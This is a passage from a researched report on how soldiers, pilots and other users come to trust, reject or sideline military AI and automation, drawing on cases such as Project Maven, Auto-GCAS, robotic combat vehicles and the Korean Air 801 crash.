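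Ukrainian soldiers could openly stop using a drone that didn't work. One told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine had also cut the time needed to test and approve a drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks, so a replacement was usually on its way. Some American companies then did better by testing their products at the front. Firms backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have supplied drones for thousands of missions.

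The same soldiers have accepted AI that solves a problem they have. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300 that keeps a drone on course to its target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their strikes remain imprecise.

Senior commanders can also be sceptical of new systems. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted cheap drones with cameras, and later resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, because both looked primitive, but troops at the front insisted on having them.

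Pentagon buyers seem to have learned less from Ukraine than the manufacturers did. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and most were Switchblades. A committee from the military services had picked them, and Steckler suggests that some of its members lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. The purchase doesn't prove that the committee ignored Ukrainian complaints, because Replicator bought a larger model than most of the Switchblades Ukraine first received.

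### How Project Maven won users

The first troops to receive Project Maven's software also rejected it. The Pentagon set up the project in 2017 to use AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and its leaders promised to have it in the field by the end of the year. They met the deadline by sending algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia. According to Kraus, the troops found the software useless and disconnected it.

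A contractor then worked with them until they found some uses for it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no one watching the video had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong but, like the Copenhagen alerts, they could be worth a quick check. By the end of 2018 the military had Maven at more than 60 sites, although many potential users remained reluctant.

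The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing Maven for choosing targets in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors changed the system in 90-day cycles. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer in charge, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed technical requirements, and sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did it better. Soldiers then tried the results in exercises, some of which ended with live fire. Engineers sat beside them, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them. The prime contractor could bring in new companies quickly and drop those that didn't deliver.

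Soldiers doubted the system at first, and one told the researchers that it didn't work. Many came to trust it with experience, though not in all conditions. When they noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off. In one case a change in the weather had reduced the accuracy, and the developers reworked the algorithm to handle it. Lee and See would call this trust with good specificity, since the soldiers stopped trusting one function while it was failing and kept using the rest.

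Maven had strong backing from above, so its success did not come from letting soldiers choose for themselves. C4ISRNET reports that Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the army's first "AI-enabled Corps". But he judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets, not by whether the software had reached its planned milestones. A complaint that helped soldiers work faster therefore counted as progress instead of looking like disloyalty, as it did in the Apache programme.

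Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps presumably did this in exercises, which are easier than a war. Probasco also set out to explain a success and mostly interviewed people who had helped to create it. Other programmes may have used short cycles and resident engineers and failed anyway, so the study can't show that these methods were enough.

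The war in Ukraine probably also helped, because it gave the corps real work to do with the system. From 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on one day.

Soldiers may have valued Maven for more than its AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in evaluations by the corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These are the latest public figures, and the system may have improved a lot since. But soldiers were already using it widely when it was less accurate than they were. Maven also gave them direct access to satellite images and sent each strike request through the chain of command electronically, replacing slow manual work, so an analyst could reject many of the AI's detections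 and still save hours.

Some users check less carefully. In Manson's book, one officer describes approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Troops who once disconnected the system could now be relying on it too much.

Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

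Some of these users had no real alternative. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's AI chief has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Once the older systems are gone, an analyst who dislikes Maven will still be counted as a user, so wide uptake does not show that a system is safe.

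### What the rejected systems had in common

In each of these cases, troops had something else that did the job better, and they could see the difference in their own work.

| System | Main problem for users | What they could use instead | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow drone with Apaches | Slow to launch, limited by weather, distracting for pilots | The Apache's own sensors and other surveillance aircraft | The army ended the pairing in 2025 |
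| DCGS-A | Hard to use and unreliable | Palantir's software, if they could get it | The army chose Palantir in 2019, after a lawsuit |
| IVAS, first version | Soldiers hit fewer targets and were slower | Their existing equipment | The army ordered a redesign |
| American drones in Ukraine | Vulnerable to jamming, expensive, hard to repair | Cheap drones they could modify | Some makers improved their products at the front |
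| Maven, first version | Most detections were wrong | Watching the video themselves | Soldiers and engineers reworked it together |

None of these is a clear case of algorithm aversion, because nobody had shown the troops that the new system was better. The buyers had been measuring other things. The army chose the Shadow because it was familiar and could connect to an Apache, defended DCGS-A for the number of sources it covered, and surveyed IVAS users without setting a pass mark. Maven's first managers met their deadline, but the troops unplugged the software.

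The systems had different faults. The Shadow was a useful aircraft assigned to the wrong job. Analysts wanted software that did what DCGS-A was meant to do, but from another supplier. The IVAS headset made soldiers worse at shooting, and a new supplier or assignment wouldn't have fixed that without a new design. The Switchblade's problem was partly outside its makers' control because the enemy was adapting to the weapon. More training might have helped some analysts use DCGS-A, but it couldn't have enabled the Shadow to fly in high winds.

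Troops also varied in how freely they could refuse a system. Ukrainian soldiers stopped using a bad drone, and American analysts could at least send a request up the chain of command. Apache units could leave their Shadow drones behind, but the army still counted the pairing as a success.

These cases can't show how often troops are right to reject a system. Journalists and auditors investigate expensive failures, so they are less likely to report on a useful system that soldiers neglected for no good reason. The early resistance to cheap drones in Ukraine was a mistaken rejection of a useful system, but it came from commanders rather than front-line users.

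Persisting with an unpopular system can be right, as it was with Maven, or can waste a decade, as it did in the Apache programme. A commander might have found it hard to tell the two cases apart at first, since troops had set both systems aside. But Maven's developers then changed the software every few months in response to complaints, and soldiers could see whether it had improved. In the Apache programme, the army kept much the same drone in the same role while conditions got harder for it.

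### The "AI-first" strategy of 2026

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a strategy to make the whole military an "AI-first" fighting force. It required the armed forces to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless Congress has written them into law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the call for speed. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

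Parts of the strategy answer the complaints of troops who waited years for better software. Analysts in Afghanistan would have welcomed a board that could waive purchasing rules. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the old barriers needed to go. But they reported in mid-August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about progress.

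The Pentagon has sped up purchases while cutting the office that tests what it buys. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the staff of that office, DOT&E, which had reported the poor results with IVAS. Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74% of staff and 80% of the budget, while Kane and Chaudhry say staff fell by roughly half. The staff figures may differ because one includes contractors. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

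Kane and Chaudhry argue that less testing will lead to less use, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. Some evidence supports this. The West Point cadets followed advice more often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Steckler also reports that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

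But Maven's rapid growth in 2026 suggests that use doesn't simply depend on testing, since Kane and Chaudhry themselves say that nobody knows how accurate it was during the war with Iran. Ukraine's drones also spread after the government cut testing to two weeks. Steckler thinks that is acceptable for cheap drones, which soldiers can test in the field and throw away, but not for complex systems that make or shape decisions to kill. An analyst may never learn that the AI misidentified a building, particularly if the building has been destroyed, whereas a pilot sees at once when a drone fails to take off. With less testing, the greater danger may be that troops use a system heavily without any way of knowing when they should set it aside.

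The 30-day rule could make this harder. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps spent several cycles learning where Maven's algorithms failed. If a new model with different strengths and faults arrives every few months, what soldiers learned about the last one may mislead them. Maven's developers also changed it often, but they worked alongside soldiers as they did so, which the 30-day rule doesn't guarantee.

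The latest figures suggest that US forces do use general-purpose AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the site, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. On those figures, about 17% of personnel were near-daily users and 43% had never tried it. Before the current administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

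*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites a senior official whose weekly figure is higher than the other official's total for everyone who has ever used the site. One of the officials may have been counting accounts or visits, or using newer data. Both figures come from the department, which wants the numbers to rise, and neither shows whether people acted on the chatbots' answers. They are also weak evidence about combat, where a soldier has more to lose from a wrong answer than someone drafting a memo.

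## Field trials of soldiers and pilots working with autonomous systems

Field trials can show what troops do with an AI system after they open it, which the Pentagon's user counts can't. Researchers watch soldiers or pilots carry out a task with the system and ask them about it afterwards. Many of these trials study human-autonomy teaming, in which people and partly autonomous machines share a task and adjust to each other. Before buying thousands of a machine, the armed forces hope to learn from the trials whether troops will use it.

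### What the trials measure

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording behaviour. Some questionnaires ask before the trial how readily a person trusts technology in general, and others ask afterwards about the particular machine. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five behaviours worth recording in aviation: how often the operator follows the system's recommendations, hands it a task she could do herself, takes back control, or leaves it alone even when it makes mistakes, and how quickly she responds to its prompts. Other researchers record pulse or gaze, but Ranes and colleagues left out bodily measures because the suitable ones indicate stress more directly than trust.

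Pilots who report more trust in an autopilot may still take back control from it more often. Suppose two pilots each spend an hour testing an autopilot that flies mock dogfights while they manage the radar. The first rates her trust in it at 85 out of 100 but takes over eight times, because the safety rules require it whenever another jet comes within 500 feet. The second rates her trust at 30 but takes over only once, because the radar keeps her too busy to fly. Researchers would misjudge which pilot relied on the autopilot more if they had only the questionnaires, and which pilot trusted it more if they had only the flight log.

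The researcher can't tell from these records which pilot behaved sensibly without also knowing when the autopilot was about to make a mistake. If it made eight dangerous errors in each flight, the first pilot may have caught them all, while the second missed at least seven.

In a study by Ranes and colleagues, 17 serving military aviators handled four simulated flying tasks at once and could switch on automation for each one. The automation was 90% reliable in some trials and 70% in others. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They handed over some tasks more readily than others, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Task scores were about one point higher for each extra 10% of time with the automation on, although the aviators didn't feel any less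 busy. With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but a trust questionnaire would have been a poor way to predict what these aviators did.

### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The most thoroughly studied case in military aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It is conventional automation rather than modern AI. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of death among fighter pilots. Pilots do this when they become disoriented, fixate on a target, or lose consciousness in a hard turn.

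Auto-GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't act on. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the designers followed three principles, in order of priority: the system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off.

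Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a needless pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the jet to enemy fire. To find out what pilots would count as needless, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these flights the developers concluded that the system should act when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Test pilots said it didn't act sooner than they would have.

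Earlier designers had set the limit as a fixed height above the ground, which suits only one rate of descent. A jet descending at 500 feet per second covers 750 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 100 feet per second covers 150 feet. If the limit were 750 feet, the system would take control of the slower jet 7.5 seconds before impact, six seconds earlier than necessary, which would probably anger its pilot.

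*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014), a paper on the same research, describes surveys and interviews with 15 test pilots who had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of 2.5 years. Eleven of them marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most had trusted it too little at first, and now trusted it only slightly less than they thought its capability justified. The pilots considered this remaining scepticism part of their training.

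The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it appears. The pilots marked their first impressions from memory. They also judged the system's capability themselves, so if a pilot greatly overrated Auto-GCAS and trusted it accordingly, his mark would still have been on the ideal line.

The interviews are more informative about how pilots might misuse the system or do without it. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. Several thought it would help their colleagues but believed they were too good to need it themselves. Others had heard, after a crash, that it didn't work, but the aircraft that crashed turned out not to have it. The pilots also disagreed about two arrowheads on the display, which move toward each other as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the system takes over. The arrowheads warn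 the pilot that the system is about to take over, but a bold pilot could use them to judge how low she can fly before it does.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that pilots who had helped to test the system may have been biased in its favour. The air force began using it on operational F-16s in September 2014, and a later study followed pilots in ordinary units. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the study's first year these pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. They remained sceptical of it, tended to blame its faults on hardware, and trusted it more when they heard of lives it had saved. They didn't think an activation harmed anyone's reputation, which may have made the system easier for proud pilots to accept. The arrowheads remained a concern because they could still change how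 pilots flew.

By May 2020 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, and more than 600 of the air force's F-16s carried it, according to Defence Blog. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 saves. One of the pilots saved was a student from an Arizona squadron who lost consciousness in 2016. In 2001 a test pilot and a photographer died when their F-16, which didn't have the system, flew into the ground.

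Every pilot on the list of saves had left Auto-GCAS on, so the list can't show how many others switched it off. The papers on the test pilots give no figure either. But leaving the system on hardly interferes with a pilot's flying, since it acts only in the last seconds before a crash.

### Pilots and AI in a dogfight

A pilot needs much more trust in an AI that flies the whole dogfight. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust in autonomous combat aircraft (DARPA's *ACE*). An AI beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in August 2020, but Dan Javorsek, the programme's manager, said in Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that the real goal was to build teams of people and machines. The pilot would direct the wider battle while the AI flew the aircraft. If she had to watch every turn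 it made, she would have little attention left for the battle.

Test pilots made some of the first trust flights in a two-seat L-29 jet at the University of Iowa. The AI worked out the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, according to *Automating Flight Control*. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the test pilots' bodily responses. DARPA was also considering measuring where pilots pointed their heads and, as is done with self-driving cars, the number of miles between disengagements.

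By November 2021, the contractor SoarTech had built a model of pilots' trust in the AI from their actions and bodily responses (Halldale, *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, 2021). SoarTech had not yet compared that trust with what the AI could do, so it couldn't tell whether the pilots trusted the AI too much or too little.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which the programme partly funded, tested a way to help pilots divide their attention. Participants flew in real combat manoeuvres with a simulated autopilot that appeared to be in control, while they worked on other combat tasks. The researchers mainly recorded their gaze, head position, workload and trust. With an aid that guided their attention, participants did better at their tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance and lower workload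 are clear benefits, but whether the extra trust is one depends on how good the autopilot is, and this one was only simulated.

In the programme's best-known flights, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. A safety pilot in the X-62A could disable the AI, but DARPA said in 2024 that nobody had needed to do so during the dogfights. Officials called the AI's performance impressive but refused to give its win-loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A later made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights, using data from the jet's own sensor.

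The safety pilots left the AI in control, which is encouraging, but their behavior is a poor guide to what a combat pilot would do. A safety pilot's main job is to watch the AI, with strict rules about when to step in, whereas a combat pilot would have to decide how much to watch it while under fire.

### Robotic combat vehicles

In summer 2020 the US Army tested four robotic combat vehicles with a platoon of ordinary soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado. The vehicles were old troop carriers that engineers had converted to run without a crew. Two soldiers in a separate armoured vehicle controlled each robot, one driving and the other working the gun and sensors. The robot could find its own way between points on a map, and software helped to spot targets, but a person decided whether to fire. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020) reports that the platoon trained for two weeks, practised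 live fire for one and then manoeuvred with the robots for two.

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores of four crews operating robotic combat vehicles in seven shooting exercises each. The crews reached the qualifying mark in 23 of the 28 exercises, and the least experienced crew had four of the five failures. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, both drivers and gunners rated the robots' trustworthiness below the neutral score of 4, with averages of 1.57 and 3.50 respectively.

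The soldiers could control the robots by hand and often did, even after substantial training, so the good shooting scores are not evidence that the autonomy worked well. Manual driving is not clear evidence of distrust either, because the robots had a speed limit in autonomous mode, partly for safety. A driver who trusted the robot might still have taken over to keep up with the platoon.

The gunners also rated the robots' autonomous driving poorly, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the drivers' opinion. If so, the eight robot operators didn't form eight independent views, which makes the ratings even less certain. Distrust could spread the same way to other soldiers in a unit who have never tried the machine.

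Many of the soldiers' complaints were practical:

- Drivers couldn't hear anything around the robot, because nobody had thought to fit a microphone.
- They couldn't feel soft sand or a dangerous slope, as they would have from inside the vehicle.
- The robot couldn't tell a shallow puddle from a deep hole full of water.
- The gun and its sights bounced too much on the move for the targeting software to work well.
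- Operators had to drive, fight, send reports and arrange the evacuation of casualties, often all at once.

Officials gave a more positive account. Ross Coffman, the general in charge of the programme, was amazed that soldiers needed only about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. In AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, he called the experiment 100% successful because officials had learned from it, a standard that almost any experiment would meet. Brewer and colleagues, who work for the army's research laboratory, found that soldiers were slow to adopt the new technology. Both accounts could be true if the controls were easy to learn but the autonomy wasn't worth using.

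The army acted on what it learned. It concluded that the robots needed a more dependable control link, steadier sensors and weapons, and better autonomous movement (Aliotta, 2022, *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*). The last two needs closely match the soldiers' complaints. In 2022 a cavalry squadron at Fort Hood, Texas, tried 12 newer robots in four platoons, on scouting and security missions against soldiers playing the enemy.

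Mandel Machart, who maintained the robots' communications network, said soldiers were starting to feel comfortable sending the robots on risky scouting missions and were discussing how robots could free some of their crews for safer work. Aliotta's article gives no trust scores or figures on manual control to compare with those from 2020, so its only evidence of improvement is Machart's impression. Cory Wallace, the officer responsible for the robots' requirements, warned in the same article that soldiers would seldom take a robot out of the garage unless it was useful and they could depend on it.

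### AI options for battle managers

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, in which AI suggested options to the staff who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. After the first experiment, an official said that machine support could dramatically reduce decision time and improve decisions (MilitarySpot, *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, 2025).

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a target. Six companies and a military team watched battle managers work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. The tools were about as accurate as the people, despite the headline's claim that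 AI boosted accuracy.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. More options help only if someone can tell which are valid. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though developers thought one adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If 70% of 300 options were valid, a battle manager would have to avoid 90 invalid ones, and even at 90% she would have to avoid 30.

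In the third experiment, American, British and Canadian operators used AI to plan whole courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and what support it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the people's plans, 48% were viable, compared with 97% of the best AI tool's.

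The speed advantage is large enough to be convincing, but the 97% is harder to interpret. It compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with typical human performance. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced problems such as closed airfields by hand.

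Ashley Nguyen, a US Air Force lieutenant who took part, had doubted that AI could handle such complex decisions. She trusted it more after using it, though she described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. A plan could apparently count as viable and still need work. Organisers watched for made-up or irrelevant output, and a senior official said his team had seen none.

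The operators made the final decisions, so they could have rejected any option. But Henley gives no figures for how often they accepted a plan unchanged, corrected it or rejected it. Those figures would be better evidence of future use than Nguyen's change of mind, and could also show whether operators were approving plans without checking them.

### From the trial to everyday use

Auto-GCAS is the only one of these systems whose published record lets us compare what testers said with what ordinary users later thought. The test pilots predicted operational pilots' reactions fairly well, including the risk that the display would encourage them to fly lower. The test pilots flew real jets, and the developers had dealt with their main objection before other pilots received the system. That success is a weak basis for predicting how soldiers will treat robots, though, because a pilot can forget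 about Auto-GCAS until she needs it, while a soldier has to decide repeatedly whether to let the robot drive.

The chance to refuse a system also varied widely between trials, as did the information about whether anyone took it.

| Trial | Could users refuse the system or take control? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviators in a simulator | Yes, for each task | Yes, depending on the task and their workload |
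| Auto-GCAS, test pilots | Yes | No figures reported |
| AI dogfights in the X-62A | Yes, the safety pilot could disable the AI | Not during the dogfights, according to DARPA |
| Robotic vehicles, 2020 | Yes, they could drive and aim by hand | Yes, for many tasks |
| Robotic vehicles, 2022 | Aliotta doesn't say | No figures reported |
| AI battle plans, third experiment | Yes, operators made the final decisions | No figures reported |

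Conditions in a trial can make a system look more acceptable than it will be in service. Engineers are usually on hand to repair it, as Machart was with the robots' network. At Fort Hood, engineers and technicians also collected the soldiers' feedback, according to the U.S. Army's *Cavalry troopers explore future of robotics at Fort Hood* (2022). A soldier may be more polite about a machine to the people who built it than to her friends. Participants also know that senior officers are interested in the result, and at Fort Carson those officers came to watch.

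Other conditions make a system look worse. The robots of 2020 were early prototypes with a speed limit, and soldiers had used them for only a few weeks. Low trust was a reasonable response to those machines and doesn't mean that soldiers would reject a better version. Trials can therefore underestimate real use as well as overestimate it, so an army can't correct the results simply by assuming that real use will be lower.

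Trust also changes over longer periods than most trials last. Wang and six colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, conducted from 2021 to 2023, in an aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. They describe trust as forming, holding steady or declining over time, even when the autonomous flights go normally. A questionnaire at the end of a two-week trial measures trust only at that moment, often while the machine is still new and the crew are still curious.

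The accounts of DASH and most of those about the robots come from the military. This affects which figures the public sees, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The army was still praising the pairing of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones after some units had started leaving the drones behind. Official enthusiasm about a new robot is therefore weak evidence that soldiers will use it. The low trust scores from Fort Carson are more credible because they came from the army's own researchers, who had little to gain from reporting them.

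Soldiers' specific complaints are probably the most useful result of a short trial. Engineers can't work out what to change from a trust score of 1.57, but they can add a microphone if a driver complains that he can't hear the robot's surroundings. To predict everyday use, the army would need to leave the robots with a unit for several months after the engineers left, let the soldiers decide when to use them, and record how often they did.

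## How sidelining a system leads to accidents

Sidelining a system becomes dangerous when other people have arranged their work on the assumption that it is in use. For example, a hospital that buys software to score patients' risk of deterioration may decide that its nurses can make fewer rounds at night. Its patients then depend on scores that nobody may be reading. When nobody else relies on the system, as with a robot that soldiers leave in the garage, sidelining it wastes money but seldom hurts anyone.

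### How the harm builds up

Suppose 100 patients a year deteriorate at night on the ward, and nurses on hourly rounds find 70 of them in time. If nurses ignore the new score but keep up the rounds, the ward doesn't get the extra protection it paid for, but it is no more dangerous than before. Now suppose managers halve the rounds. Nurses on the remaining rounds find 50 patients, and managers expect the score to identify another 30. If nurses act on the score, they find 80 patients, ten more than before the hospital bought it, but if they ignore it, they find only 50, 20 fewer than before. Managers may not notice for a long time, because nurses still tick the boxes.

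Alert fatigue can also spread from a bad system to a good one. A nurse who dismisses twenty useless pop-ups a shift may dismiss a true allergy warning from much better software in the same way.

A bad system also tends not to improve if nobody uses it. Project Maven's software improved because soldiers who disliked it told engineers what was wrong. If nurses don't open the score, nobody learns that it raises false alarms after surgery or reports the problem to the developer.

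After an accident in a hospital, investigators may find a record of a correct warning and the name of the person who didn't act on it. They can easily blame her, especially if nobody counts the earlier false warnings. If the hospital disciplines her, the false alarms that led her to ignore the system will continue, and her colleagues may start obeying every alarm or keep their dismissals out of the records.

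### A test for blaming the accident on sidelining

An ignored warning isn't necessarily the cause of the accident that follows. To blame the accident on sidelining, an investigator should be able to show three things:

- The system was right about the danger, or would have been if it had been switched on.
- Its output came, or would have come, in time for someone to act.
- Acting on it in the normal way would have changed the outcome.

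If a patient's score jumps to 85 two minutes before an artery bursts, the score is right, but no doctor could arrive in time. Petrov's alarm fails the first condition, that the system be right, because there were no missiles.

Why the user disregarded the system is a separate question. She may have distrusted it, missed the warning, had orders to do something else, or started her shift after somebody else had switched it off. Even if the case passes the test, her decision may have been reasonable if nearly all the earlier alarms had been false.

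The accidents below involved older automation that followed fixed rules, not modern AI. They are useful because official investigators examined them closely, in some cases second by second.

### The silenced alarm at Guam

Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributes the crash to the captain's badly prepared and badly flown approach and to the other two flight crew members' failure to check what he was doing. It also finds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, contributed to the crash by deliberately silencing an alarm on the ground.

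The alarm was part of the controllers' radar software and warned them when an aircraft was too low. Controllers at Guam thought it gave too many false warnings, and their facility asked for a change. From February 1995 the software suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The alarm had covered a radius of 55 miles, so it now worked only in a ring one mile wide, about 4% of the original area and nowhere near the airport. The FAA's representatives called this a temporary solution but couldn't give investigators the specific reasons for it. The agency's summary of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, cites "reliability concerns".

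FAA evaluators noticed the change in July 1995 but listed it as information, so nobody had to act on it. Their next report, in April 1997, didn't mention it. Yet managers at the FAA's technical centre later testified that the alarm was a safety-critical service. The FAA had left the system almost useless for two and a half years. In the seventeen days after the crash, it adjusted the software to reduce false warnings and restored the alarm to full operation.

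Investigators and FAA staff simulated the alarm with its original settings and found that it would have sounded 64 seconds before impact. By then the approach controller had handed the flight to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The approach controller would have had to warn the tower controller, who would have had to warn the crew. He was also on the phone to another control centre for the first eight of those 64 seconds.

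According to the NTSB, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact. That would have left 52 seconds for the warning to reach them, or 44 if the approach controller had finished his call first. The tower controller was handling no other aircraft. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time, which seems right, so the silenced alarm passes the test.

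It is less certain that the controller would have responded. Even after the FAA adjusted the software, controllers reported about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have heard about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. The NTSB says controllers would be expected to watch the system vigilantly, but people seldom stay vigilant after so many false alarms. If this controller had responded promptly to only one alarm in four, leaving the system on would have given the flight at most a one-in-four chance. The FAA therefore removed less protection than one would assume from the 64 seconds alone, but it still removed some.

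### Warnings in the Korean Air cockpit

The crew also had an automatic system that called out the aircraft's height and warned of danger. Twelve seconds before impact it called "minimums", meaning they had reached the lowest height at which they could continue without seeing the runway. Nobody responded. Three seconds later it warned that they were descending too fast, and the first officer said, "sink rate okay". He called for the crew to abandon the landing six seconds before impact, but by then they could escape only if the captain climbed aggressively.

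The "minimums" call passes the test, because an immediate climb would probably have saved the aircraft. The descent warning probably passes too, although the margin was smaller. The third warning, a silent altitude alert on the approach controller's second display, fails because it appeared about six seconds before impact. The controller didn't notice it, but even if he had, he couldn't have got a message through the tower to the crew in that time.

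There is no sign that the crew disregarded the cockpit system because they distrusted it. The captain had said he was sleepy and seems to have expected to see the runway at any moment. The "minimums" call may also have been confusing. It was based on height above the ground, but the crew would have been watching their altitude above sea level, which was still about 280 feet above the approach minimum.

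The captain was also paying attention to the airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, which he should have ignored because it was out of service for repairs. The crew had been told this, but forty seconds before impact he was still asking whether it was working. In the same minute, he may have relied on the unusable signal and failed to act on a correct warning.

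More than two years later, on 29 September 1999, an FAA representative told the NTSB that the Guam tower was receiving audible altitude warnings. In mid-October the agency admitted that the tower wasn't. The tower had the equipment, but the alarm could sound only if the approach facility transferred responsibility for an aircraft's data, and the facility never did. The FAA corrected this on 24 October, after the NTSB had asked about it.

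### Southall

On 19 September 1997, the driver of a high-speed train from Swansea to London missed two signals warning him to slow down. The train then passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died.

The train carried two systems that could have helped him, but neither was working. The Automatic Warning System sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a caution or stop signal, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't acknowledge it. Staff had isolated the system because it had developed a fault. Automatic Train Protection, a more advanced system that British railways were still trying out, was switched off. It calculates a safe speed and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it.

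Automatic Train Protection clearly passes the test, because it would have slowed the train whether or not the driver was paying attention. The case for the simpler warning system is a little weaker, because drivers can cancel its horn with a button and carry on. On a busy line they do this so often that it can become a reflex. Still, the horn would have sounded in time, twice, and would probably have made a distracted driver look up.

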